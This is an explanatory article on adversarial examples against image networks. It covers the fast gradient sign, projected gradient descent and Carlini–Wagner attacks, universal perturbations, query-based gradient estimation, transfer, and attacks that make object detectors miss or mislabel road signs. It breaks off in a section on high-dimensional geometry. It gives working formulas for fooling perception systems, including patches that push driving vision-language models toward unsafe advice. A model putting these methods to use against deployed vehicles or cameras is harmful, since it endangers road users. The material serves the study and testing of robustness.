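# Adversarial examples that make neural networks misread terrain and objects, and why they are hard to detect

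## What an adversarial example is and how networks read a scene

An adversarial example is an image, or a real scene in front of a camera, that someone has deliberately altered so that a neural network misreads it, although its true content has not changed. For example, drivers will still stop at a stop sign with a few stickers on it, but a network may label it a speed limit sign. The difference between the original input and the altered one is called the perturbation. Some perturbations are too faint for a person to see, while others are visible but look like dirt, graffiti or decoration.

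Adversarial examples matter in practice because cars, robots and mapping services depend on neural networks to interpret camera images. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists traffic sign recognition, vehicle detection, lane segmentation and laser scan interpretation among the driving tasks they threaten.

### From a photograph to a confidence score

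A photograph shows a road crossing open ground, with a stop sign beside it. A computer stores the photograph as a grid of pixels, and each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue. In the common 8-bit format, each number is a brightness level from 0 to 255. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a typical input size for image networks, has 150,528 numbers. Researchers generally divide each number by 255, so the values run from 0 to 1 and one brightness step is 1/255, or about 0.004.

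A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It multiplies the pixel values by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple function (often one that just replaces negative numbers with zero), and repeats these steps on the results, layer after layer. Training sets the weights without anyone specifying what a stop sign looks like. A program runs labelled pictures through the network, computes a loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the loss.

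If the network's job is to choose among classes, its last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. A standard formula called softmax then converts the logits $z$ into confidences $p$ that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a sign classifier has three classes and produces logits of 6 for "stop", 3 for "speed limit" and 1 for "yield". The confidences are then about 95, 5 and 1 percent. If a perturbation lowers the first logit by 2 and raises the second by 2, the classifier's answer becomes "speed limit", with a confidence of 72 percent. The confidences depend only on the gaps between logits, and the exponential in the formula magnifies those gaps, so a fairly modest shift in the logits can turn a confident right answer into a confident wrong one. Confidence calculated this way need not match how often the network is right, especially on inputs unlike those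 in its training.

### Four ways to interpret the same scene

What counts as a wrong answer depends on the task. The simplest task is classification, in which the network assigns one label to the whole image. A network trained on types of landscape might label the photograph of the road "grassland". A network trained on traffic signs should output "stop" if it receives only the part of the picture that contains the sign.

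An object detector locates objects as well as naming them. It proposes many boxes at different places and sizes, gives each a class and a confidence score, and discards those that score too low. In the example scene, it should return a tight box around the sign, labeled "stop sign". This gives an attacker more kinds of failure to aim for. The detector can mislabel the sign, score its box below the threshold and discard it, or report boxes where there is nothing. But the attack is also harder. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, point out that the attacker must defeat the classification in multiple boxes of different scales at once.

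Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel a class, such as road, vegetation or sky. A 224-by-224 image gets 50,176 labels, so the output can be partly wrong. A perturbation might change the label of a strip of road to "vegetation" and leave the rest of the map correct. That error could be harmless at the horizon but serious just in front of the vehicle's wheels.

Depth estimation assigns each pixel a distance. Monocular depth estimation does this from a single camera image, without a second viewpoint or a laser. The network outputs a quantity instead of choosing among classes, so it doesn't produce the usual logits and confidences. If a sign is 20 metres away, few people would call an output of 21 a failure, but most would call 40 a failure. The success rate of an attack on depth estimation therefore depends on how large an error the evaluator chooses to count as a failure, unlike the success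 rate of an attack on classification.

### Measuring the alteration

Write $x$ for the original image, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $x+\delta$ for the adversarial example. To compare one attack with another, researchers need a number for the size of $\delta$, and two measures dominate. The L∞ measure is the largest change to any single value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The L2 measure is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

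$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

A perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much an attack can change an image. Under an L∞ budget of 4/255, an attack may change every pixel value, but none by more than four brightness steps.

The two measures can rank the same perturbations in opposite orders. Shifting all 150,528 values by 4/255 gives an L∞ size of about 0.016 and an L2 size of about 6.1. Turning a single black pixel white gives an L∞ size of 1, the largest possible, but an L2 size of only about 1.7. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, used handwritten digits to argue that L∞ is the better choice for recognising objects. With the 1s left out, the closest pair of different digits by L2 was a 4 and a 9, at a distance of 2.83, yet random noise that left a 4 still a 4 moved it 4.8 from the original. Under L∞, the noise was the smaller change, as it should be,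 at 0.3 compared with 0.76 for the closest pair of different digits.

The budget guarantees that the right answer has not changed, so researchers can score a network on altered images without paying people to label them again. Goodfellow says it is a common misconception that the budget is meant to keep the change invisible, though small budgets do tend to hide it. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used software package for such attacks, explains that a larger ε makes a wrong answer more likely but also makes the perturbation easier for a human to notice.

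The budget is a weak model of a real attacker, since somebody with a can of paint has no reason to stay within 4/255. Results within a budget are good evidence about networks but poorer evidence about what an attacker would do to a road. Goodfellow describes this setup as a toy game, useful for basic research because it is clear and hard, and *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that the security case for the game's rules is much weaker than for other possible rules.

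### What the attacker wants, knows and touches

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer, so it succeeds if the classifier outputs anything but "stop". A targeted attack aims for a specific wrong answer, such as "speed limit". The difference can determine whether an attack is useful to the attacker. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder at a door with face recognition, who gains nothing by being mistaken for a random stranger and has to pass for a particular person with access.

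In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the internals. Some black-box attackers can submit images and see the network's confidence scores, some see only the final label, and some can't submit images at all. Goodfellow complains that papers use "black box" for all of these and often fail to specify which they mean. For attackers who can submit images, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An attacker who can't may build a substitute network, create a perturbation that fools it, and hope that the perturbation transfers, meaning that it also fools the real network.

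The white-box assumption is strong, but Vassilev and colleagues defend it as a way to test a system against the worst case. A white-box success rate of 100 percent therefore shows that a weakness exists, but not how often an outsider could exploit it.

*Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) divides attacks into digital ones, which change pixels after the camera has captured the image, and physical ones, which change the object itself or interfere with the camera's imaging. A physical adversarial example has to keep working when the distance, angle and light change, and a faint pattern spread over the whole picture usually does not. Physical attacks therefore tend to use something the camera can record clearly, such as an adversarial patch, which is a visible pattern confined to one area.

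### What the term leaves out

There is no agreed definition of an adversarial example, as Goodfellow, who coined the term, acknowledges. Goodfellow prefers to define it as an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. This definition requires neither a small perturbation nor a successful attack. If only successful attempts counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100 percent by definition, and nobody could measure whether a defence had helped. Attackers also don't need to compute adversarial examples. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

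Adversarial examples differ from ordinary errors because someone designs them to mislead the network. Every network makes some ordinary errors, such as mistaking an unaltered stop sign for something else.

Snow on the sign, like an attack, changes the image without changing its content, but it isn't tailored to the network's weights. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, measure robustness to natural corruption as average performance over the corruptions a camera is likely to meet. Their benchmark includes 15 types, such as snow, fog and motion blur, each at five levels of severity. Adversarial robustness is instead measured by performance under the worst perturbation within the budget, tailored to the network being tested. They found that one defence against adversarial examples, which attackers had already bypassed,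 still made a network substantially more robust to common corruptions. Good performance in bad weather therefore doesn't prove that a network can resist attacks, though a defence that attackers have bypassed may still be worth using for bad weather.

An adversarial example changes only the input to a finished network. Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the training data so that the network learns faulty weights. A backdoor attack involves both steps, with the attacker planting a trigger pattern in the training data and later showing the same pattern to the finished network. Ordinary adversarial examples exploit a weakness that comes from normal training on untampered data.

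### The discovery of 2013 and 2014

People were fooling simpler classifiers years before they tried to fool image networks. Vassilev and colleagues trace adversarial examples against spam filters back to 2004. Goodfellow recalls that until about 2013, image networks made mistakes so often that almost nobody was interested in another way to cause them. Once networks began to match people on several benchmarks, their remaining mistakes started to look strange.

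Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change, measured by L2 distance, that would make it output a chosen wrong class. They found one for every sample they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. They also added random noise to handwritten digits until the digits were barely readable, and the network still classified about half of them correctly. It classified none of the adversarial versions correctly, though a person could read them easily. This comparison rules out general fragility as an explanation, because the direction of the change matters far more than its size. The perturbations also transferred to networks with different designs and to networks trained on different images, which made it hard to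 attribute the errors to a quirk of any one network.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced this slow search with the fast gradient sign method, which needs only a single calculation per image. Their best-known picture shows a panda that a network labelled a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence, after a change about the size of one brightness step. In tests on whole collections of images, one network misclassified 89.4 percent of handwritten digits altered with a budget of 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. Another misclassified 87.15 percent of altered small colour photographs. A budget of 0.25 is large and leaves visible grey speckle. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by arguing that each pixel of a digit is in effect either ink or no ink, and that people read the speckled digits without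 difficulty.

### Two senses of "hard to detect"

The panda and the speckled digits show that "people do not notice" covers two situations. The viewer either cannot see the perturbation or sees it but attaches no importance to it, as with stickers on a sign. Physical attacks mostly depend on the second situation because, as Wei and colleagues observe, attackers usually have to keep the pattern visible to the camera. In both situations, testing whether people notice requires showing them the images.

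The other sense concerns software. An adversarial-input detector, which is unrelated to an object detector, is a program that tries to tell altered inputs from ordinary ones. Such programs can examine statistics of the image or of the network's internal activity that people can't see, but Vassilev and colleagues report that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as building a network that resists them. The real test of a detector is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the detector and designs the perturbation to get past both it and the network.

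Adversarial examples that are hard for people to notice are not necessarily hard for software to detect, and vice versa. A pattern too faint for people to see may leave statistical traces that a program can detect immediately, while software may miss a garish patch that every passer-by notices. Studies of human viewers therefore cannot show whether software would detect an attack, and a detector's score on known attacks does not show what a driver would see.

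## How a small change to an image is computed

Training uses gradients to adjust a network's weights until its loss is low. A white-box attacker, who has access to the weights, keeps them fixed and uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels to change the image so that the loss rises. An attacker without that access has to estimate this gradient from the network's outputs or compute it on another network.

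### The loss and its gradient

For a classifier the loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the confidence in the right class $y$:

$$L(x, y) = -\ln p_y(x)$$

The sign classifier described earlier began with 95 percent confidence in "stop", a loss of about 0.055. After the perturbation changed two of its logits, its confidence in "stop" fell to 27 percent and the loss rose to 1.33.

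To find which pixels to change, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written $\nabla_x L$. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the gradient is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases while all the others stay fixed. Testing the values one at a time would take at least 150,528 runs of the network. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to compute the gradients for the weights during training, computes the whole list in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

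If the perturbation $\delta$ is small, the gradient $g$ predicts the new loss by simple addition:

$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues picks the $\delta$ that makes this sum as large as the budget allows. Under an L∞ budget, each value may move by up to ε whatever the others do. The best choice is therefore to move every value by the full ε, upwards where $g_i$ is positive and downwards where it is negative:

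$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

The formula ignores the size of each $g_i$ because the L∞ limit applies only to the largest change, so leaving an unimportant pixel alone would not allow larger changes to other pixels. The attacker then clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead computes the loss for the desired wrong class and subtracts the step to reduce that loss.

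Goodfellow and colleagues designed the method to generate adversarial examples quickly enough to use in bulk during training. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that it was not designed to find the smallest perturbation. It finds the exact worst-case perturbation only for a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, changing each pixel by up to 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6 percent to 99 percent.

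### A toy example with 150,528 inputs

A linear classifier is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose it has two classes and computes one score from the image:

$$s = \sum_i w_i x_i + b, \qquad \text{confidence in the right class} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Softmax for two classes gives the right class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the right class's logit minus the other's. In this example, every weight is +0.01 or −0.01 and the image has a score of $s = +5$, so the classifier gives the right class a probability of 99.3 percent.

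The attacker has a budget of 2/255, or two brightness steps, and moves each pixel value in whichever direction lowers the score. One value contributes a change of 0.01 × 2/255, or about 0.00008, which is negligible. But all 150,528 contributions point the same way, and together they come to

$$\varepsilon \|w\|_1 = \frac{2}{255} \times 150{,}528 \times 0.01 \approx 11.8$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. The score drops from +5 to −6.8, and the classifier gives the wrong class 99.9 percent.

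If the attacker instead chooses each direction by tossing a coin, about half the contributions raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical remainder grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, and here it is about 0.03. Both perturbations have the same L∞ and L2 sizes, but the non-random one is almost 400 times as effective.

| Change to every pixel value | Score | Confidence in the right class | Confidence in the wrong class |
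|---|---|---|---|
| None | +5.0 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 2/255 in random directions | about +5.0 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 1/255 in aligned directions | −0.9 | 29% | 71% |
| 2/255 in aligned directions | −6.8 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The size of the change in the score depends mostly on the number of inputs. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with weights of the same size, the same aligned change would move the score by only 0.24. Goodfellow and colleagues show that, for $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, an aligned change moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ while the L∞ size of the perturbation stays the same.

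The example also shows why the wrong answer tends to be confident, since a larger perturbation keeps moving the score after it has fallen from +5 to zero. This classifier is less than 90 percent sure of either class only when the score is between −2.2 and +2.2, and an aligned perturbation puts the score in that range only when its size is between about half a brightness step and 1.2 steps. An alarm that went off below 90 percent confidence would catch the one-step perturbation but miss the two-step one. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, a simple linear classifier of digits got 99.9 percent of the altered images wrong with an average confidence of 79.3 percent, and a deeper network for small colour photographs had an average confidence of 96.6 percent in its wrong labels. The alarm would work somewhat better for the digit classifier than for the deeper network, but it would also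 go off for ordinary photographs that are difficult to classify.

Real networks are not linear, and their weights vary in size, but measurements suggest that the toy example partly carries over to them. Carlini and Wagner took the first 1,000 test images from each of two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs, and made an adversarial example from each image. They then moved in a straight line from each original to its adversarial version and recorded the logit of the attacker's chosen class. The logit changed almost linearly along the way, with a correlation above 0.9, so the confidence followed an S-shaped curve much like the one in the toy example.

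### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

In a real network the gradient changes as the image changes, so a direction that was right at the start may be wrong halfway through the step. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking small steps of size $\alpha$ and computing the gradient again after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$$

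The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection, which under an L∞ budget is just clipping. If a pixel value has moved more than ε from its original, the attacker sets it back to exactly ε away. The attacker also keeps every value between 0 and 1. This allows any number of steps without exceeding the budget. On the toy classifier, the extra steps would gain nothing, because the signs of the gradient never change.

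On a large network, the advantage of repeated steps over a single step depends on the attacker's goal. Carlini and Wagner compared the methods on 1,000 photographs that Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, had labelled correctly. They let each method make as large a change as it needed. In untargeted attacks, where any wrong class counts as success, a single step always succeeded, and the largest change to any pixel averaged about one brightness level. When the network had to output a particular wrong class, chosen at random, a single step succeeded 2 percent of the time and repeated steps 99 percent. One long step in a direction fixed at the start seldom ends in one particular class out of a thousand.

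The method's main use is to estimate the worst that any attacker could do within a given budget, which means solving

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y)$$

Small uphill steps may not reach the highest loss, because they can end on a lower peak. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much this matters in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They started the search from random points within the budget and found that the loss rose steadily, then levelled off after a small number of steps. For five images, they repeated the search from 100,000 starting points each. The searches ended at many different perturbations, in directions nearly at right angles to each other, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attack that uses only gradients will not find a much higher loss than projected gradient descent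 does, but concede that isolated higher peaks could exist. The evidence comes from small images, but it is why researchers use projected gradient descent as a standard test and to make examples for adversarial training.

### The smallest change that works: the Carlini–Wagner attack

Projected gradient descent fixes the size of the perturbation and looks for the most damage. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round and looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class $t$. A computer can't easily search under the condition "the answer must be $t$", because the answer jumps from one class to another. They replaced the condition with a penalty:

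$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\| + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{with every value of } x+\delta \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

The inner part of $f$ is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of $t$. With $\kappa$ at zero, the penalty shrinks as the logit of $t$ approaches that highest logit and disappears once the two are equal. The constant $c$ sets how heavily the penalty is weighted against the size of the perturbation. If $c$ is too low, the search leaves the image unchanged. If it is too high, the search reaches the wrong class quickly but does little to keep the perturbation small. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest $c$ that yields an adversarial example.

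The penalty uses logits instead of the more obvious cross-entropy because softmax is nearly flat when a network is very confident, so small changes to the image hardly affect the loss. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient about half a million times steeper at the adversarial example than at the original, so no single value of $c$ could balance the two terms throughout the search. The best of the seven penalties they compared produced perturbations about a third the size of those from the worst.

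In the toy example, the smallest L∞ change that brings the score to zero is about 0.85 of a brightness step. An image file can store only whole steps, so a change this small may be lost when the image is saved. Carlini and Wagner rounded their results to whole steps and counted an attack as successful only if it still worked afterwards. Every attack on Inception v3 did. The largest change to any pixel value averaged about one step for untargeted attacks, one and a half for randomly chosen target classes, and two and a half for the most difficult target classes.

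Searching for the smallest perturbation that fools a network helps test claims about defences, because every success sets an upper limit on the network's robustness. A failed attack is much weaker evidence of robustness. A defence called defensive distillation reportedly cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 percent to 0.5 percent. Carlini and Wagner found that it made the logits roughly a hundred times larger, so the gradients computed through softmax were often rounded to zero and the earlier attacks had no direction to follow. Their attack, which used the logits, succeeded on every image.

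The attacker uses the constant $\kappa$ to control how confident the network will be in the wrong answer. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a software package for testing networks, explains that the attack meets its goal only when the logit of the chosen class exceeds every other logit by at least $\kappa$. With two classes, a lead of 5 means a confidence of 99.3 percent. With 1,000 classes, a lead of 10 guarantees at least 95 percent, however the other logits are arranged. An alarm for low confidence therefore mainly catches attackers who stop as soon as the label changes, because an attacker who knows about the alarm can set a larger $\kappa$. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of the field, high-confidence attacks generally need larger perturbations but also transfer to other networks more often.

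### One perturbation for many images

The perturbations so far are made to measure: a pattern computed for one photograph has no particular claim to work on the next. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether a single pattern $v$ could change the label of most images. Their definition has two conditions, a limit on the size of $v$ and a minimum share of images whose label must change:

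$$\|v\| \le \xi, \qquad P\left(\text{label}(x+v) \ne \text{label}(x)\right) \ge 1-\rho$$

Here $\xi$ is the budget, and $\rho$ is the share of images that may keep their label. The algorithm starts with $v$ at zero and goes through a set of sample images. Whenever an image plus $v$ still gets its original label, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would move the image into another class, adds it to $v$, and clips the result to the budget. It repeats this process over the whole set until the share of sample images that keep their label is at most $\rho$.

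Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built each pattern from 10,000 photographs, with a limit of ten brightness steps, then tested it on 50,000 others. On six networks, the patterns changed between 78 and 94 percent of the labels. Even a pattern built from 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, changed over 30 percent of the labels on one of the networks. These figures count any change of label, including on images that the network had already got wrong, so they differ slightly from an error rate. On the network they examined for the distribution of new labels, images of many kinds ended up in a few dominant classes, which the algorithm had found without anybody choosing them.

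A universal perturbation suits an attacker who can't run a computation for every image, such as someone trying to interfere with a live camera. It needs a larger budget, ten steps instead of the one or two that were enough for a single photograph. Newer models are still vulnerable. *LAMP* (2026) describes universal perturbations for models that read text together with several images, and reports that success rose with the budget. The gains had levelled off at the chosen budget of 12/255, and a larger one would mainly have made the pattern easier to see.

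All six networks of 2016 were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Many current systems use vision transformers, which cut the image into tiles and compute how each tile relates to the others. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites recent studies as finding that universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks have limitations on transformers.

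### Estimating the gradient from answers

An attacker who can submit images but can't see the weights has no way to run backpropagation. If the system returns scores, though, the attacker can measure slopes directly: change the image slightly, submit it, and see whether the loss has gone up or down. Doing this separately for each of 150,528 values would be slow. Natural evolution strategies, a common alternative, changes all of them at once in a random direction $u_j$, tries the opposite direction as well, and averages the results over $N$ such pairs:

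$$g \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left[L(x+\sigma u_j) - L(x-\sigma u_j)\right] u_j$$

A direction that raises the loss gets a positive weight in the average, and one that lowers it gets a negative weight. The constant $\sigma$ sets how far each trial moves. The estimate is noisy, but an attacker only needs a direction that is right more often than wrong. The attacker can then take a step and estimate again.

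Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, used this method in a driving simulator to attack three models that view the road through a camera and recommend an action in words. Because the models answer in words, the ordinary loss is useless, so the researchers scored each answer by how closely its meaning matched the sentence they wanted, such as advice to accelerate. Each adversarial patch took about 6,000 queries. Published attacks on object detectors have used from under 100 to 100,000 queries. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, consider the high end impractical because the system's owner could easily notice so many repeated submissions.

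### Transfer and how to measure it

The attacker can avoid querying the target network by computing the change on a substitute network and then using the altered image against the target. This can work because separately trained networks respond to some of the same patterns. The simplest measure of this transfer is the attack's success rate on the target. Some researchers instead divide that rate by the success rate on the substitute.

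Dividing a perturbation's success rate on another network by its rate on the network it was made for can mislead, because a low rate on its own network raises the ratio. Fernandez and colleagues report ratios of 0.73 to 0.91 for their patches. They list one pair of models at 0.85, but the success rates were 71.7 percent on the patch's own model and 72.1 percent on the other, which by their formula gives just over 1. The raw success rates are less likely to mislead. In a simulated approach to a crosswalk, the patches succeeded 72 to 84 percent of the time on the models they were made for, and 58 to 72 percent on the other two.

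Faint perturbations of photographs usually transfer less well to other networks. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), an untargeted attack made on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, succeeded on that network 100 percent of the time. It succeeded 41.0 percent of the time on ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, 33.4 percent on Swin-B and 16.2 percent on ViT-B, the last two being transformers. The attack had a generous budget of 16/255. The paper describes targeted transfer with a budget of 4/255 as an overly strict test.

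An attack computed against several substitutes at once is more likely to fool the target, because a perturbation that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reports an attack computed jointly on four convolutional networks. It succeeded at least 99 percent of the time on those four, 32.2 percent on a plain vision transformer, and 52.6 to 67.5 percent on three transformers that borrow ideas from convolutional networks.

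The kind of network also affects transfer. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found transfer rates of 91 to 93 percent between vision transformers trained on medical images. Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that attacks made on the convolutional Inception v3 succeeded much less often against a vision transformer than attacks made on a vision transformer did against Inception v3. An outsider who knows nothing about the target might succeed most of the time or about one time in six, so a single transfer rate means little without the two networks, the budget and the attacker's goal.

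### Misleading an object detector

As Nguyen and colleagues explain, the training loss of an object detector typically adds up three errors for each predicted box:

$$L_{\text{det}} = \lambda_1 L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{object}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{box}}$$

The class term measures whether the box has the right label. The object term measures whether the detector was right that the box contains an object, and the box term measures how far the box's position and size are from the correct values. Some detectors have no separate object score and also use the class confidences to judge whether a box contains an object.

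For an untargeted attack, the attacker can raise the whole sum by the gradient methods above. To cause a particular failure, the attacker targets only the relevant terms. To make the detector miss a stop sign, the attacker lowers the object scores of the boxes around it. Raising object scores where there is only road or sky makes the detector report objects that don't exist. To have the sign read as something else, the attacker minimises the loss computed with the false label. The same approach works for the other tasks if the attacker sums the pixels' classification losses for semantic segmentation, or the errors in distance for depth estimation.

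The objective must also cover many boxes at once, because of a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest score and discards others that overlap it too much. If the perturbation suppresses only the best box around a stop sign, the next best takes its place.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NumbOD*, an attack on both the boxes and their labels, select the best boxes for each object and minimise a sum of two main terms:

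$$J = J_{\text{box}} + \lambda J_{\text{class}}, \qquad J_{\text{class}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\ln p_n^{\text{true}} - \ln p_n^{\text{background}}\right)$$

The class term lowers the score of each object's true class and raises the score for "background". The box term moves the corners of each predicted box towards the top left corner of the image, where the box shrinks to nothing. Two more terms push the perturbation towards fine texture rather than broad shapes.

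They measured the damage by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that counts a detection as correct only if its label is right and the predicted box overlaps the true one enough. With changes to each pixel limited to 8/255 of the full range, their attack cut the score of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, from 51.0 to 0.4. The fast gradient sign method cut it to 17.8, and projected gradient descent cut it to 4.0.

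The box term is less clearly necessary to an attack than the class term. When Zhou and colleagues removed the class term, the detector's score rose from 0.38 to 8.67, but removing the box term raised it only to 0.41. This is partly because a perfectly placed box with the wrong name earns no credit in the scoring. Zhou and colleagues argue that a detector that makes this error is only half fooled. One rival attack brought the score down to 1.5 but left the boxes on the main objects, so a vehicle using them would still detect something in its way. An attacker can therefore concentrate on the class scores to produce a false name, but must also deal with the boxes to make the object disappear.

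Taking more steps strengthens attacks on detectors, as it does targeted attacks on classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues ran an untargeted attack on Faster R-CNN with a budget of 10/255. One step lowered the detector's precision by 17 percent of its original value, and ten steps lowered it by 56 percent.

Perturbations made for one detector transfer weakly to others. Nguyen and colleagues made perturbations on each of seven detectors and tested them on all seven. The attack cut precision by 8 to 43 percent on the detector it was made for. When the attacks were transferred to other detectors, the average cut for each detector attacked was 4 to 11 percent. In a separate test on a larger set of images, random noise of the same L∞ size lowered the precision of the same detectors by about 2 to 6 percent. For each detector, noise would account for more than half of the average damage from transferred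 attacks. The comparison is a little unfair because the attack was aimed at causing false labels, not at lowering precision, but it shows why transfer figures need a noise baseline.

Combining four substitute detectors gave better results. The perturbations then cut the precision of detectors outside the group by 6 to 28 percent, and recent models trained on both images and text lost the least. All these perturbations were digital. For a patch or sticker on a real object, the attacker usually averages the objective over many simulated views. In *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) needed a wider range of simulated conditions for detectors than for classifiers, probably because a detector also uses an object's surroundings to decide what it is.

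## Why trained networks respond to changes people ignore

Gradients show which pixels to change, but they don't explain why a network trained on correct labels is so sensitive to those changes. An early guess was that deep networks are too irregular. A network with millions of weights might have pockets of error so numerous that one lies near every photograph, yet so small that ordinary photographs almost never fall into one. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that this guess fits badly with transfer, because separately trained networks would be unlikely to develop the same pockets. They proposed almost the opposite, that networks are too regular. Later researchers looked for the cause in the geometry of images, in the training data, and in the way networks store what they have learned.

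### Networks that are nearly linear

Engineers build networks from parts that respond almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this makes deep networks vulnerable in the same way as a linear classifier, where thousands of tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. They moved an image of a handwritten 4 along the direction given by the fast gradient sign method and plotted the logits of all ten digits. The plots consisted of nearly straight segments, and the network kept giving the same wrong answer over long stretches. Because errors fill such broad regions, an attacker needs to find only roughly the right direction.

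Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is far from linear and gives a confident answer only when the image is close to a stored template. The attack made it misread 55.4 percent of digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 percent, compared with 60.6 percent on ordinary digits. This low confidence is at least a sign that something is wrong. But the RBF network handles normal variation in handwriting poorly, and when the researchers tried deeper networks of a similar kind, the ones that resisted attack had high error even on their training images.

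Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether the errors came from quirks of individual networks, which would average out over a group. They trained twelve networks from different random starting points and averaged their answers. The group's error rate was 91.1 percent on perturbations designed against all twelve networks, and still 87.9 percent on perturbations designed against just one.

Goodfellow and colleagues propose that adversarial examples made for one network also fool others because networks trained for the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. They made adversarial digits using a deep network and showed them to a linear classifier. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time. The deep network and an RBF network, which are very different, agreed in 54.3 percent of such cases, far more than the 11 percent or so expected from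 choosing at random among nine wrong digits. The researchers attribute this agreement to a linear component in the RBF network's behaviour, but acknowledge that their hypothesis doesn't explain every shared mistake.

A direct test produced evidence against the strict version of the linear explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the output follows one exact linear formula until an internal unit switches on or off, and then follows another. If the strict version were true, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different pieces, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. A looser version is still consistent with this result, because the output can change almost linearly along a path that crosses many pieces, as the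 logits measured by Carlini and Wagner did. But near-linearity explains the success of quick, one-step attacks better than it explains vulnerability in general, because researchers have found that less linear classifiers are not more robust.

### Errors are never far away in many dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to the high-dimensional space of images. Nobody can write down the exact distribution of photographs, so they designed a task with a distribution they could specify exactly. The network is given a point in 500 dimensions and has to decide which of two spheres it lies on. The spheres have the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3.

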